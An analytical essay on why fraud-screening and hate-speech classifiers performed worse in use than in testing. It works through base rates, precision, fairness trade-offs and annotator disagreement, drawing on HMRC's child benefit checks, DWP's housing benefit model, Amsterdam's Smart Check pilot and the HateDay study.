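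The pilot's 129 cases from Northern Ireland were enough to reveal the fault to anyone who split the results by nation. When MPs asked why the pilot had not revealed it, Jonathan Athow of HMRC suggested that there may have been too few cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps 140, for the problem to become apparent (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, January 2026 hearing). But if the success rate there had been 54%, as it was across the whole pilot, about 69 of the 129 families would have been ineligible, and the probability of finding 28 or fewer by chance is far below one in a million.

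Northern Ireland supplied only about 3% of the matches in each stage, so the problem with the Dublin route barely affected the overall success rate. Leaving out Northern Ireland's cases raises the first rollout's ineligible share from 39% to 40%. The Dublin route therefore explains almost none of the difference between the pilot and the rollout, although it explains much of the harm to families in Northern Ireland.

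### Three official figures for wrongful suspensions

HMRC gave Parliament several counts of how many families whose benefit it had suspended were in fact eligible. It had confirmed 14,994 as eligible (63%) by the end of November 2025 and 17,048 (71%) by the end of December. In March 2026 it lowered the number to 13,700 because of a counting error, and press reports put the share at around 60%.

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, explains that the earlier counts had wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened. In September Marks supplied corrected figures for every month:

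| | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 (11%) | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | 13,700 (58%) | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 14,400 (61%) | 100 |

On the corrected figures, the confirmed share of wrongful suspensions rose steadily. In December it was 54%, which was a minimum because 10,000 cases were still open. If all of them had turned out to be eligible, the share would have been 96%.

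Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, while people who had emigrated might never see the letter, so the open cases were not a random selection. In December only 8% of the closed cases were ineligible, and some critics took this as a sign that the scheme had caught almost nobody. By the end of February the figure had risen to 41%, because HMRC had decided most of the remaining cases. Marks of HMRC had told MPs at the January hearing to expect a final figure of 30% to 50%.

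The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's decisions that a claimant was ineligible were later overturned on appeal. This reconciles two sets of figures for the pilot. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that 2,600 claimants were removed, which would be 71% of the enquiries, and in November 2025 HMRC still described the result as nearly three-quarters. Subtracting 14% from 2,600 leaves about 2,240, which is almost exactly the National Audit Office's count and 61% of the enquiries.

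In the first rollout, the number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider. Marks expects the remaining requests to lower the rate by at most about one percentage point. If 14% of the original 9,600 decisions were reversed, as in the pilot, the final rate would be about 35%.

### A risk that officials called "remote"

Before the rollout, HMRC officials assessed the risk that travel data would wrongly mark families as having emigrated. They judged the risk "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of any harm "minimal", according to documents that The Detail obtained under freedom of information law. They thought appeals could correct mistakes.

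"Remote" is a defensible description of the chance of a mistake for a family picked at random. In the pilot, the match wrongly flagged 1,938 of roughly 198,000 eligible families, a false positive rate of about 1%, and the payroll check lowered that rate to 0.7%. But for a family that had just received a letter, the chance that HMRC was mistaken was 39% even with the payroll check. Screening all 6.9 million families at the pilot's rates would have suspended payments to nearly 49,000 eligible families.

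HMRC also took the pilot's 61% success rate as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments before hearing from the family. The rate looked good because HMRC's other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time. A success rate of 39% is not unusual for this kind of work (earlier tax credit enquiries had a rate of about 40%), but it is a weak basis for stopping a family's income before hearing from them.

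HMRC wrote that weekly meetings would quickly identify problems and allow officials to halt the scheme. By mid-September 2025 it had opened about 2,000 enquiries, more than enough to reveal a large drop in the success rate once the families had replied or appealed. HMRC did not wait for those outcomes before increasing new enquiries from fewer than 300 a week to more than 5,000. The busiest week began on 20 October, after HMRC had become aware that something was wrong. The National Audit Office found that no senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme, and that staff at a workshop had agreed to drop the payroll check without a formal assessment of the risks.

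### The second rollout

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, at first opening only 50 new enquiries a week. It put the payroll check back at the start of the process, added ferry and rail records, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Families now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends any payment. The initial letter also asks for less evidence than in the first rollout, when people who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

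By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The new figure excludes people whom the payroll check cleared at the start. Excluding them from the first rollout's figure too raises it to about 51%, so there is not yet evidence that targeting has improved beyond the effect of restoring the payroll check. The second rollout's figure may still rise if cases involving people who have emigrated take longer to decide, as they did in the first.

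The clearer improvement is that an eligible family flagged by mistake now keeps its payments throughout the check, provided it replies in time, even if the travel data are as unreliable as before. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024. It is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference, this time with a safeguard for absences that came before the claim.

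### The housing benefit model

The Department for Work and Pensions uses an algorithm to mark some housing benefit claims as high-risk so that officials will review them, and it also did worse in use than in its pilot. In the pilot, two out of three high-risk claimants were receiving the wrong amount. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the proportion was one in three after three years of use, based on data that Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained from the department. The group estimates that the unnecessary reviews cost about £4.4 million, or £22 for each of the 200,000 people in its headline, not counting the time and worry of the people under review.

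Big Brother Watch gives no explanation from the department for the drop. A lower base rate could account for it, but only if the base rate fell a lot. The odds that a flagged claim was wrong went from 2 to 1 in the pilot to 1 to 2 in use, so the prior odds would have had to fall by a factor of four. If one claim in ten was wrong at the time of the pilot, only about one in 37 could have been wrong afterwards. Even if the shares before rounding were 64% and 36%, the prior odds would have had to fall by more than two thirds.

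A fall that large seems unlikely. The department says in a written answer from October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that fraud across all benefits peaked at 3.0% in the financial year ending in 2022 and is now 2.2%. These figures cover only fraud and are a loose guide to housing benefit, but a fall of that size would lower precision from 67% to about 59%. The peak probably also came during the three years in which the algorithm did worse than its pilot.

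The department may instead have lowered its threshold, as in the invented Lavender example. If it reviewed three times as many claims as the pilot's threshold would have selected, and one in six of the additional claims was wrong, precision across all the reviewed claims would be one in three.

A successful first year can have the same effect. Once officials have corrected the worst claims, they won't find those errors again in the second year, but the algorithm may keep flagging the same people because their circumstances still look risky. The base rate among high-scoring claims could then fall sharply while the rate for housing benefit as a whole barely changed.

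The yearly share of wrong payments, both in a random sample of all claims and at each level of the risk score, would help to separate these explanations. A steady share in the random sample would rule out a general fall in the base rate. If claims with a given score were also wrong as often as before, the department had probably lowered its threshold. If they were wrong less often, either the scores had become less informative or earlier reviews had already corrected the errors.

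### Fraud, error and silence

Both schemes counted a "hit" whenever a review ended with a change to the claim or a finding against the claimant, and both governments' and critics' accounts tend to discuss hits as if they were frauds. They can be at least four different things:

| | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A parent hides a move abroad to keep the money | Proof of the move and of dishonesty |
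| Claimant error | A parent moves and doesn't realise that the claim must end | Proof of the move |
| Official error | A parent reports the move, but the office goes on paying | The office's own records |
| Unproven claim | A parent doesn't answer the letter | Nothing yet, since the parent may still be eligible |

People who knew all the facts could still disagree about some cases. HMRC had previously found some emigrants because they had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving. A parent who had done this might reasonably say that they had told HMRC, while an official might reply that the parent had to tell the child benefit office.

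HMRC holds no breakdown of fraud and error among the claimants it found non-compliant, according to a Treasury minister's answer from January 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). Yet the National Audit Office reports that HMRC monitored the scheme partly by the number of "confirmed fraudulent cases" as a percentage of cases opened. Without evidence of what each parent knew or intended, that measure can only have counted ineligible claims as fraud.

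HMRC probably ruled many people ineligible because they did not reply. At the end of December 2025, it had found only about 1,000 people ineligible, and Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC was treating those who had answered neither calls nor letters as having left the country. Two months later the number found ineligible was 9,600. Not replying is evidence of emigration, since someone who has moved abroad may not receive a letter sent to their old address. But an eligible parent who had moved house within Britain or given up on a 14-page letter would probably not reply either. Successful appeals in the pilot show that about one in seven ineligible decisions was wrong, and counting eligible parents who never appealed would raise that share.

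Suppose officials review 100 flagged claims and record 40 hits, made up of 6 frauds, 20 claimant errors, 6 official errors and 8 claimants who never replied. Precision is 40% if every hit counts, 32% if only claims that officials have shown to be wrong count, and 6% if only fraud counts. A longer questionnaire could raise the 40% figure by discouraging replies, even if it identified no more people who had left the country.

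For housing benefit, "the wrong amount" can mean too little as well as too much, so a review that finds an underpayment counts as a hit. Such a case should be included when measuring how well the algorithm finds incorrect payments, but not when measuring how well it detects fraud.

The same distinction matters in the department's most recent statement on machine learning, an answer to an MP dated 22 October 2026 and published by UK Parliament. The MP had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The department said that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. It also said that it is extending reviews of Universal Credit claims "at risk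 of being incorrect", without saying how it selects them. The answer does not rule out using a model to choose claims for these reviews, which might later lead to a fraud investigation.

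## Amsterdam's test of a welfare screening model

Like the British pilots, Amsterdam measured how often its welfare screening model's flags were right, but it also measured which groups the model wrongly flagged and ran the same test on its caseworkers. City officials wanted the model, Smart Check, to take over the first review of each application, when a caseworker decides whether to send it to investigators. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep people out of debt, since residents who receive too much must pay it back.

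The Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists the code. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests on that data itself. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. It also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it,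 and an official from another department made the final decision. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, so a wrong flag can harm the applicant even if the city then approves the application.

### "Worth investigating" as a label

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The reference label recorded whether city staff had judged the application "investigation worthy", a much looser category than proven fraud. An investigation can end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a corrected form. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

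The phrase can also refer to how a case looked before the investigation or how it turned out afterward. An unexplained bank transfer may be well worth investigating and turn out to be a gift from an aunt. Flagging that case is correct if the label records whether the suspicion was reasonable, but a false positive if the label records whether investigators found anything wrong.

Bias in such labels affects both training and testing. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 100 people whose applications contain serious errors. Staff label all of these applications as worth investigating, along with 5% of the sound applications in the first group and 10% in the second. The labels then mark 145 applications as worth investigating in the first group and 190 in the second. A model trained on them will treat features that are common in the second group, such as frequent changes of address,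 as signs that an application is worth investigating, even if group membership is not an input.

Testing the model against the same labels hides the problem. A model that copied every label would appear to have no false positives in either group, even though it flagged twice as many sound applications in the second group. But a model that flagged only the 200 applications with serious errors would appear to miss 31% of the cases labelled worthy in the first group and 47% in the second.

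### The first model's errors by group

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on recent applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals.

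Lighthouse Reports gives enough figures for the first model to work out the last two rows of this table:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 59% |

The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is about 30% by the city's measure and 70% by the false positive rate. It is larger by the false positive rate because that rate counts only people whose applications did not deserve investigation, and fewer non-Dutch applicants were labeled that way. But precision was higher for non-Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were right more often.

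The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical because an evaluator can calculate it from the flagged cases and the size of each group, without knowing whom the model missed. But it varies with the base rate. A model with the same false positive rate in two groups would still wrongly flag a smaller share of the group in which more of the cases merit investigation.

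### Why the gaps could not all close

No adjustment could have made every row of the table equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal sensitivity at once. A classifier that finds any true cases can equalize all three only if it makes no false positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

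The proof follows from the odds formula used earlier, in which a flag multiplies the prior odds by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. If both rates are the same in two groups, different prior odds must give different precision. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants each, with 500 applications worth investigating in group A and 200 in group B, and a classifier with 60% sensitivity:

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same precision |
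|---|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Not worth investigating | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 75% | 43% | 75% |

The theorem only rules out closing all the gaps. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing one kind of bias will invariably increase another. But if the first model had found more of the Dutch applicants' errors without adding wrong flags, the gaps in sensitivity and precision would both have narrowed.

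The analysis so far treats 47% and 60% as the true base rates, but they are only the rates at which staff judged applications worthy of investigation. Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 53, and 35 of those flags counted as correct. Suppose that staff had judged 13 of the 100 worthy only because they were more suspicious of foreigners, and that the model had flagged ten of those 13. The true base rates would then be equal, and the theorem would no longer rule out equal treatment. Precision for non-Dutch applicants would fall from 67% to just under half, so flags on them would be wrong more often than flags on Dutch applicants, rather than less often as the staff's labels imply. A measured difference in base rates therefore can't justify a difference in error rates until someone has checked the labels.

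### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applications worth investigating if they came from Western nationals and less if they came from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications not worth investigating.

Suppose the data hold 100 past cases from each group, of which 40 are worthy of investigation among the Western nationals and 60 among the non-Western. Counting each worthy Western case as 1.25 cases and each worthy non-Western case as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. Swapping the two weights for the unworthy cases brings those totals to about 50 as well, so signs of nationality no longer help the model predict which cases are worthy. This correction is sound if biased staff caused the whole difference between 40 and 60. If non-Western applicants really did make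 more mistakes, perhaps because they were filling in forms in a second language, the weights would wrongly train the model to treat the two groups' rates as equal.

In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and the city found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else also grew substantially, and the model had already wrongly flagged these parents more often. The city had not tested whether the model treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal figures for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

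### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It flagged more applicants than caseworkers would have, although its main purpose was to flag fewer. Its flags proved justified about as often as the caseworkers' flags. The journalists' articles don't give counts for either result. Caseworkers had flagged around 7% of the beneficiary population, and at that rate they would have flagged about 110 of the 1,600 applicants. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, so at most about 55 of those flags would have been justified.

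The comparison with caseworkers may be weaker than it sounds. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the human baseline comes from an earlier period, with different applicants.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training applications were worthy of investigation, because labels existed only for applications that staff had chosen to investigate (the problem of selective labels). If 7% of ordinary applications deserved investigation, and the scores were calibrated on evenly split data, a score of 0.56 would mean a 9% chance that an application deserved it. An application would need a score above 0.93 to be more likely than not to deserve it.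 These figures are probably too pessimistic, since applications that never aroused suspicion should be easier to clear than those in the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, and would have raised precision if the model ranked applications well.

The group differences were harder to explain. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. This reversed the first model's bias and matched the pattern the city had found among its caseworkers.

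### How a bias can reverse

Chance could account for some of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 110 people in a pilot with equal numbers of men and women, chance alone would produce a split of 60 to 50 or wider about two times in five. A gap of 22% would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 315 people, a fifth of all applicants. That is possible, given how many people the first model flagged in testing.

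The mix of applicants may also have changed. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of people with several past addresses and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 40% of women in the test have several addresses, it wrongly flags 22% of the men and 18% of the women. If those proportions are reversed among the pilot's applicants, the same model wrongly flags 22% of the women and 18% of the men. Reweighting is vulnerable to this kind of shift because it relies on inputs that happened to correlate with nationality in the old data.

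The city had also chosen its correction after seeing the gap in one set of applications, and a correction fitted to one set tends to work better on that set than on others. Finally, the staff who judged the flags may have applied a different standard once their verdicts affected real claims. If they had become more willing to overlook small errors by women, more of the flags on women would have counted as wrong.

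The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

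### Whether the city should have begun

In the evaluation's favor, it stopped a flawed system after 1,600 applications. The city might otherwise have used it for every applicant for years. The evidence that the model was ineffective seems a better reason for stopping than the evidence of bias, which a larger sample might not have confirmed. The model was meant to reduce investigations, but it increased them without finding errors at a higher rate.

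Stopping the test did not make the screening fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose choices its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, thought the city should never have started the experiment. It first heard of the plan in autumn 2021, and its objections led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use.

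The base-rate argument from the 3% figure is only partly convincing. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so its own base rate was higher, and the rarity of fraud is an equally strong objection to screening by caseworkers. That reply would not have troubled the council, which, according to its long-standing member Anke van der Vliet, had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The argument from rights doesn't depend on error rates, so no pilot result could have answered it. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

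Benefit recipients elsewhere share some of this distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

The two positions are closer on how to test such a model than on whether to use one. The city could have had Smart Check score new applications without showing caseworkers the scores. This would have revealed the excess flags without exposing anyone to an extra investigation, but it would not have shown whether those flags were justified.

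Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see how far bias affects enforcement. Random checks would give the city labels that don't depend on anyone's suspicion and base rates that caseworkers' choices had not distorted, though investigators would still have to agree on what counts as an error. They would also have to check many people who had done nothing wrong. The city would need about 2,500 random checks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 3% in one from 4.5% in another.

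## Hate speech and toxicity detection on social media

Hateful posts are rare in ordinary traffic, so a researcher who labels posts at random, much as Amsterdam planned its random checks, pays people to read thousands of harmless ones. Many researchers instead search for posts that are likely to be hateful, which raises the share of hate in their datasets. For *Hate Lingo* (2018), researchers kept tweets that contained listed hate terms and addressed another user directly, and labellers judged 97.8% of a sample to be hateful. About 31% of the test posts are hateful in HateXplain, a dataset that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses to study disagreement.

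### A random day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech detectors on ordinary Twitter traffic. From the 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four mainly English-tweeting countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. Tweets counted as hateful if they attacked or threatened people because of a group they were thought to belong to, and as offensive if they only contained something like swearing or insults. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

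HateDay tested publicly available detectors on its tweets, on older academic datasets and on HateCheck, a suite of test cases for known weaknesses. Average precision was 9.4% on the HateDay tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck.

Part of the fall in average precision from 40% to 9.4% comes from the difference in base rates. Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, and it depends on the base rate. A detector that scored posts at random would get about 0.7% on HateDay and about 31% on a dataset like HateXplain. The fall therefore doesn't show that the detectors had become worse at ranking posts. Comparing AUROC on the two kinds of data would help to show whether they had, as would removing hateful posts from the academic data until they made up 0.7% of it.

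The base rate probably doesn't explain all of the fall, because the fall varied so much by language. Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, went from 58.9% to 10.1% in English but only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French. Detectors did better where the academic datasets concentrated on the same targets of hate as real tweets (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples). Attacks on political groups, for example, were common on Twitter but scarce in the datasets. However, India had both the highest base rate and the best score, so the base rate may explain some of this pattern. The samples also contain few hateful tweets. Kenya's had 31, so an estimated sensitivity of 50% there would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

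### Why offensive posts cause false positives

Offensive tweets share swear words and insults with hateful tweets, and they were between 2.5 and 19 times as common. On average, they made up 32% of the best detector's 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In five of the twelve samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

An invented detector shows how this works. It flags 80% of hateful posts, 20% of offensive ones and 0.5% of neutral ones. The enriched test set has roughly HateXplain's mix, and the field has 0.7% hateful posts and ten times as many offensive ones:

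| Per 100,000 posts | Test set | Flagged | Field | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 31,000 | 24,800 | 700 | 560 |
| Offensive | 28,000 | 5,600 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| Neutral | 41,000 | 205 | 92,300 | 460 |
| Precision | | 81% | | 23% |

Three-quarters of the false positives in deployment are offensive posts. The prior-odds correction would have predicted a precision of 6%, far too low, because it assumes that non-hateful posts are similar in the test set and in deployment. In deployment, most non-hateful posts are neutral, and the detector rarely flags those. An evaluator can fix the correction by treating offensive and neutral posts as separate groups, using each group's share of deployment posts and its false positive rate.

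Other false positives quoted hateful language to report or criticise it. Some were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without the rest of the conversation.

The share of tweets that count as hateful depends on the definition. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) applied Twitter's policy to a larger sample from the same day as HateDay, 540,000 tweets, and found that 0.29% were hateful, less than half of HateDay's figure. One likely reason is that HateDay counted attacks on political groups, which were up to 66% of the hate in its German data, while Twitter's policy protected characteristics such as race and religion. HateDay's average also includes the country samples, and India's raises it.

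Large language models also have difficulty detecting hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could catch most hateful tweets only at very low precision. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, but it found only one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged one post that was not hateful.

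Ranking tweets works better than classifying them outright. In the 2026 audit, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best conventional detectors scored highest. At a base rate of 0.29%, a moderator reading those tweets would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. That is still too imprecise for automatic removal.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

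So far we have treated the majority label as correct, but many of the mistakes just described involve a distinction that labellers themselves dispute. In HateXplain's test set, labellers disagreed on half of the posts, and in 43% of those cases they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how disagreement among raters affects a classifier's score, using 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had people rate as toxic or not. The best published classifier had an AUROC (area under the curve of sensitivity against the false positive rate) of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that always matched the majority would score only 0.73 against the raters' individual views.

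Their method first separates raters' opinions from slips. People sometimes give a different answer when they see the same comment again. The answer a rater would give most often is their primary label, and p is the chance that any one answer differs from it. Two answers by the same person differ when exactly one of them differs from the primary label, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Jigsaw's data contain about 100,000 repeated ratings, which show how often raters contradict themselves and so make it possible to solve for p. Among comments where 55% to 60% of raters had given the same answer, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 17.6%.

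The next step removes the expected slips from the tally. If a share q of raters have "toxic" as their primary label and each rater slips with probability p, the share of "toxic" answers will be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a comment that 60% of raters called toxic, q is about 65%. The method then draws ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and compares the classifier's decision with each label. Calling the example comment toxic would be right for about 65% of people.

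A classifier that always predicted the majority's label had a precision of 77% and a sensitivity of 49%, so about half of all the stable "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most raters found acceptable. Under the same method, such a classifier was 99.7% accurate on the less contested task of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence.

The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares a real classifier with a hypothetical one. Gordon and colleagues also scored one real model both ways, and its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. That comparison is probably uneven too, because the first figure uses the model's graded scores, while the second seems to use only its yes-or-no decisions, which are what the method is meant to judge. For yes-or-no decisions, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If a tenth of the comments were toxic by majority vote, the model's decisions would have scored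 about 0.87 against the majority labels. Disagreement among annotators would then explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.73, and discarding the graded scores would explain the fall from 0.973 to 0.87.

The 0.73 figure also depends on how much of the disagreement is noise. A second method, which estimates slips from patterns across raters, gives 0.81. The researchers tested their main method on comments that some people had rated at least three times, and it closed only about a third of the AUROC gap between the raw ratings and the raters' usual answers. The true ceiling may therefore be somewhat above 0.73, but it is still well below 0.95.

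### What newer studies add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that errors concentrate on disputed posts, though they don't recalculate the 0.73 for a current model. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) uses tweets that five people had labelled as offensive or not. In earlier work on the same data, F1 was about 0.91 on tweets where all five agreed and 0.62 where they split three to two. Several newer models showed the same trend. *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 had lower precision on posts about human rights violations when the human annotators had disagreed.

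On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that a model based on BERT, an older language model, was 80% accurate on posts where the three labellers agreed and 58% accurate where they did not. Unstable labels probably cause some of that gap. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% offensive, a majority of a three-person panel will choose "hateful" only 65% of the time. A classifier that always gave the more common view would therefore be marked wrong on 35% of such posts.

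HateXplain's labellers also highlighted the words that led them to choose a label, which helps distinguish careless labelling from real disagreement. On posts where the choice was between hateful and offensive, 58% of the pairs of labellers who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words. These pairs seem to have noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds for hate.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether a model that disagrees with a human label has made an error. They gave 13 language models and three human coders the same instructions for classifying texts from 14 political science studies. On the tasks where humans were more consistent, the models matched one coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two differed. The texts concerned subjects such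 as taxes and negative campaigning, so the result may not fully apply to toxicity detection, but it suggests that replacing human labellers with language models would leave much of the disagreement in place.

### Four ways to settle a disputed label

Suppose ten people judge a post about a minority. All three raters from that minority call it hateful, as does one of the other seven. A classifier leaves the post up. Whether that was correct depends on the reference label:

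| Reference label | Was the classifier right to leave the post up? |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes, by six to four |
| Written policy | It depends on what the policy prohibits |
| Spread of views | Right for 60% of raters |
| Jury with half its seats for the minority | No, about 57% of jurors would call the post hateful |

Majority vote suits a platform's decision about a post, because the post either stays up or comes down and following the majority displeases the fewest raters. It is also cheap, gives every rater an equal say and reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But a small group that receives most of the abuse can be outvoted every time, and the resulting label doesn't record that anyone objected. A classifier trained on such labels can assign high confidence to posts that people disagree about. The BERT model's confidence averaged 71% when it misclassified posts on the border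 between hateful and offensive.

With a written policy, trained labellers apply a rule instead of their own sense of what is hateful. Users can read the rule in advance, and others can identify when a labeller misapplies it. Clearer rules can also reduce disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among their coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving people a definition of hate speech did little to help them agree.

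A drawback of a policy is that whoever writes it settles the dispute for everyone else. Agreement also doesn't show that the rule is good, since labellers who just searched for a keyword would agree perfectly. Agreement can also be high because hateful posts are rare. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues trained their annotators on batches of 100 posts until they reached 0.7 on the agreement scale, and all three annotators then agreed on 93.4% of tweets. But the 6.6% they disagreed about was more than nine times the share that was hateful, so the 93.4% is weak evidence of how well they agreed on hate.

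A third approach is to keep the disagreement and score the classifier on how well it predicts it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two such tests. In the first, a system predicts how the raters will divide. If 60% of them call a post hateful and the system predicts 50%, it is off by 10 points on each label, a total distance of 0.2. In the second, the system predicts how a particular person will label a post, after seeing examples of that person's earlier labels. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes one entry. This approach preserves information that the other methods discard, and a platform could use it to send divisive posts to human moderators. However, it needs several raters for each post, and even an exact prediction of a 60–40 split doesn't settle what to do with the post, since following the majority would still go against the wishes of the other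 40%.

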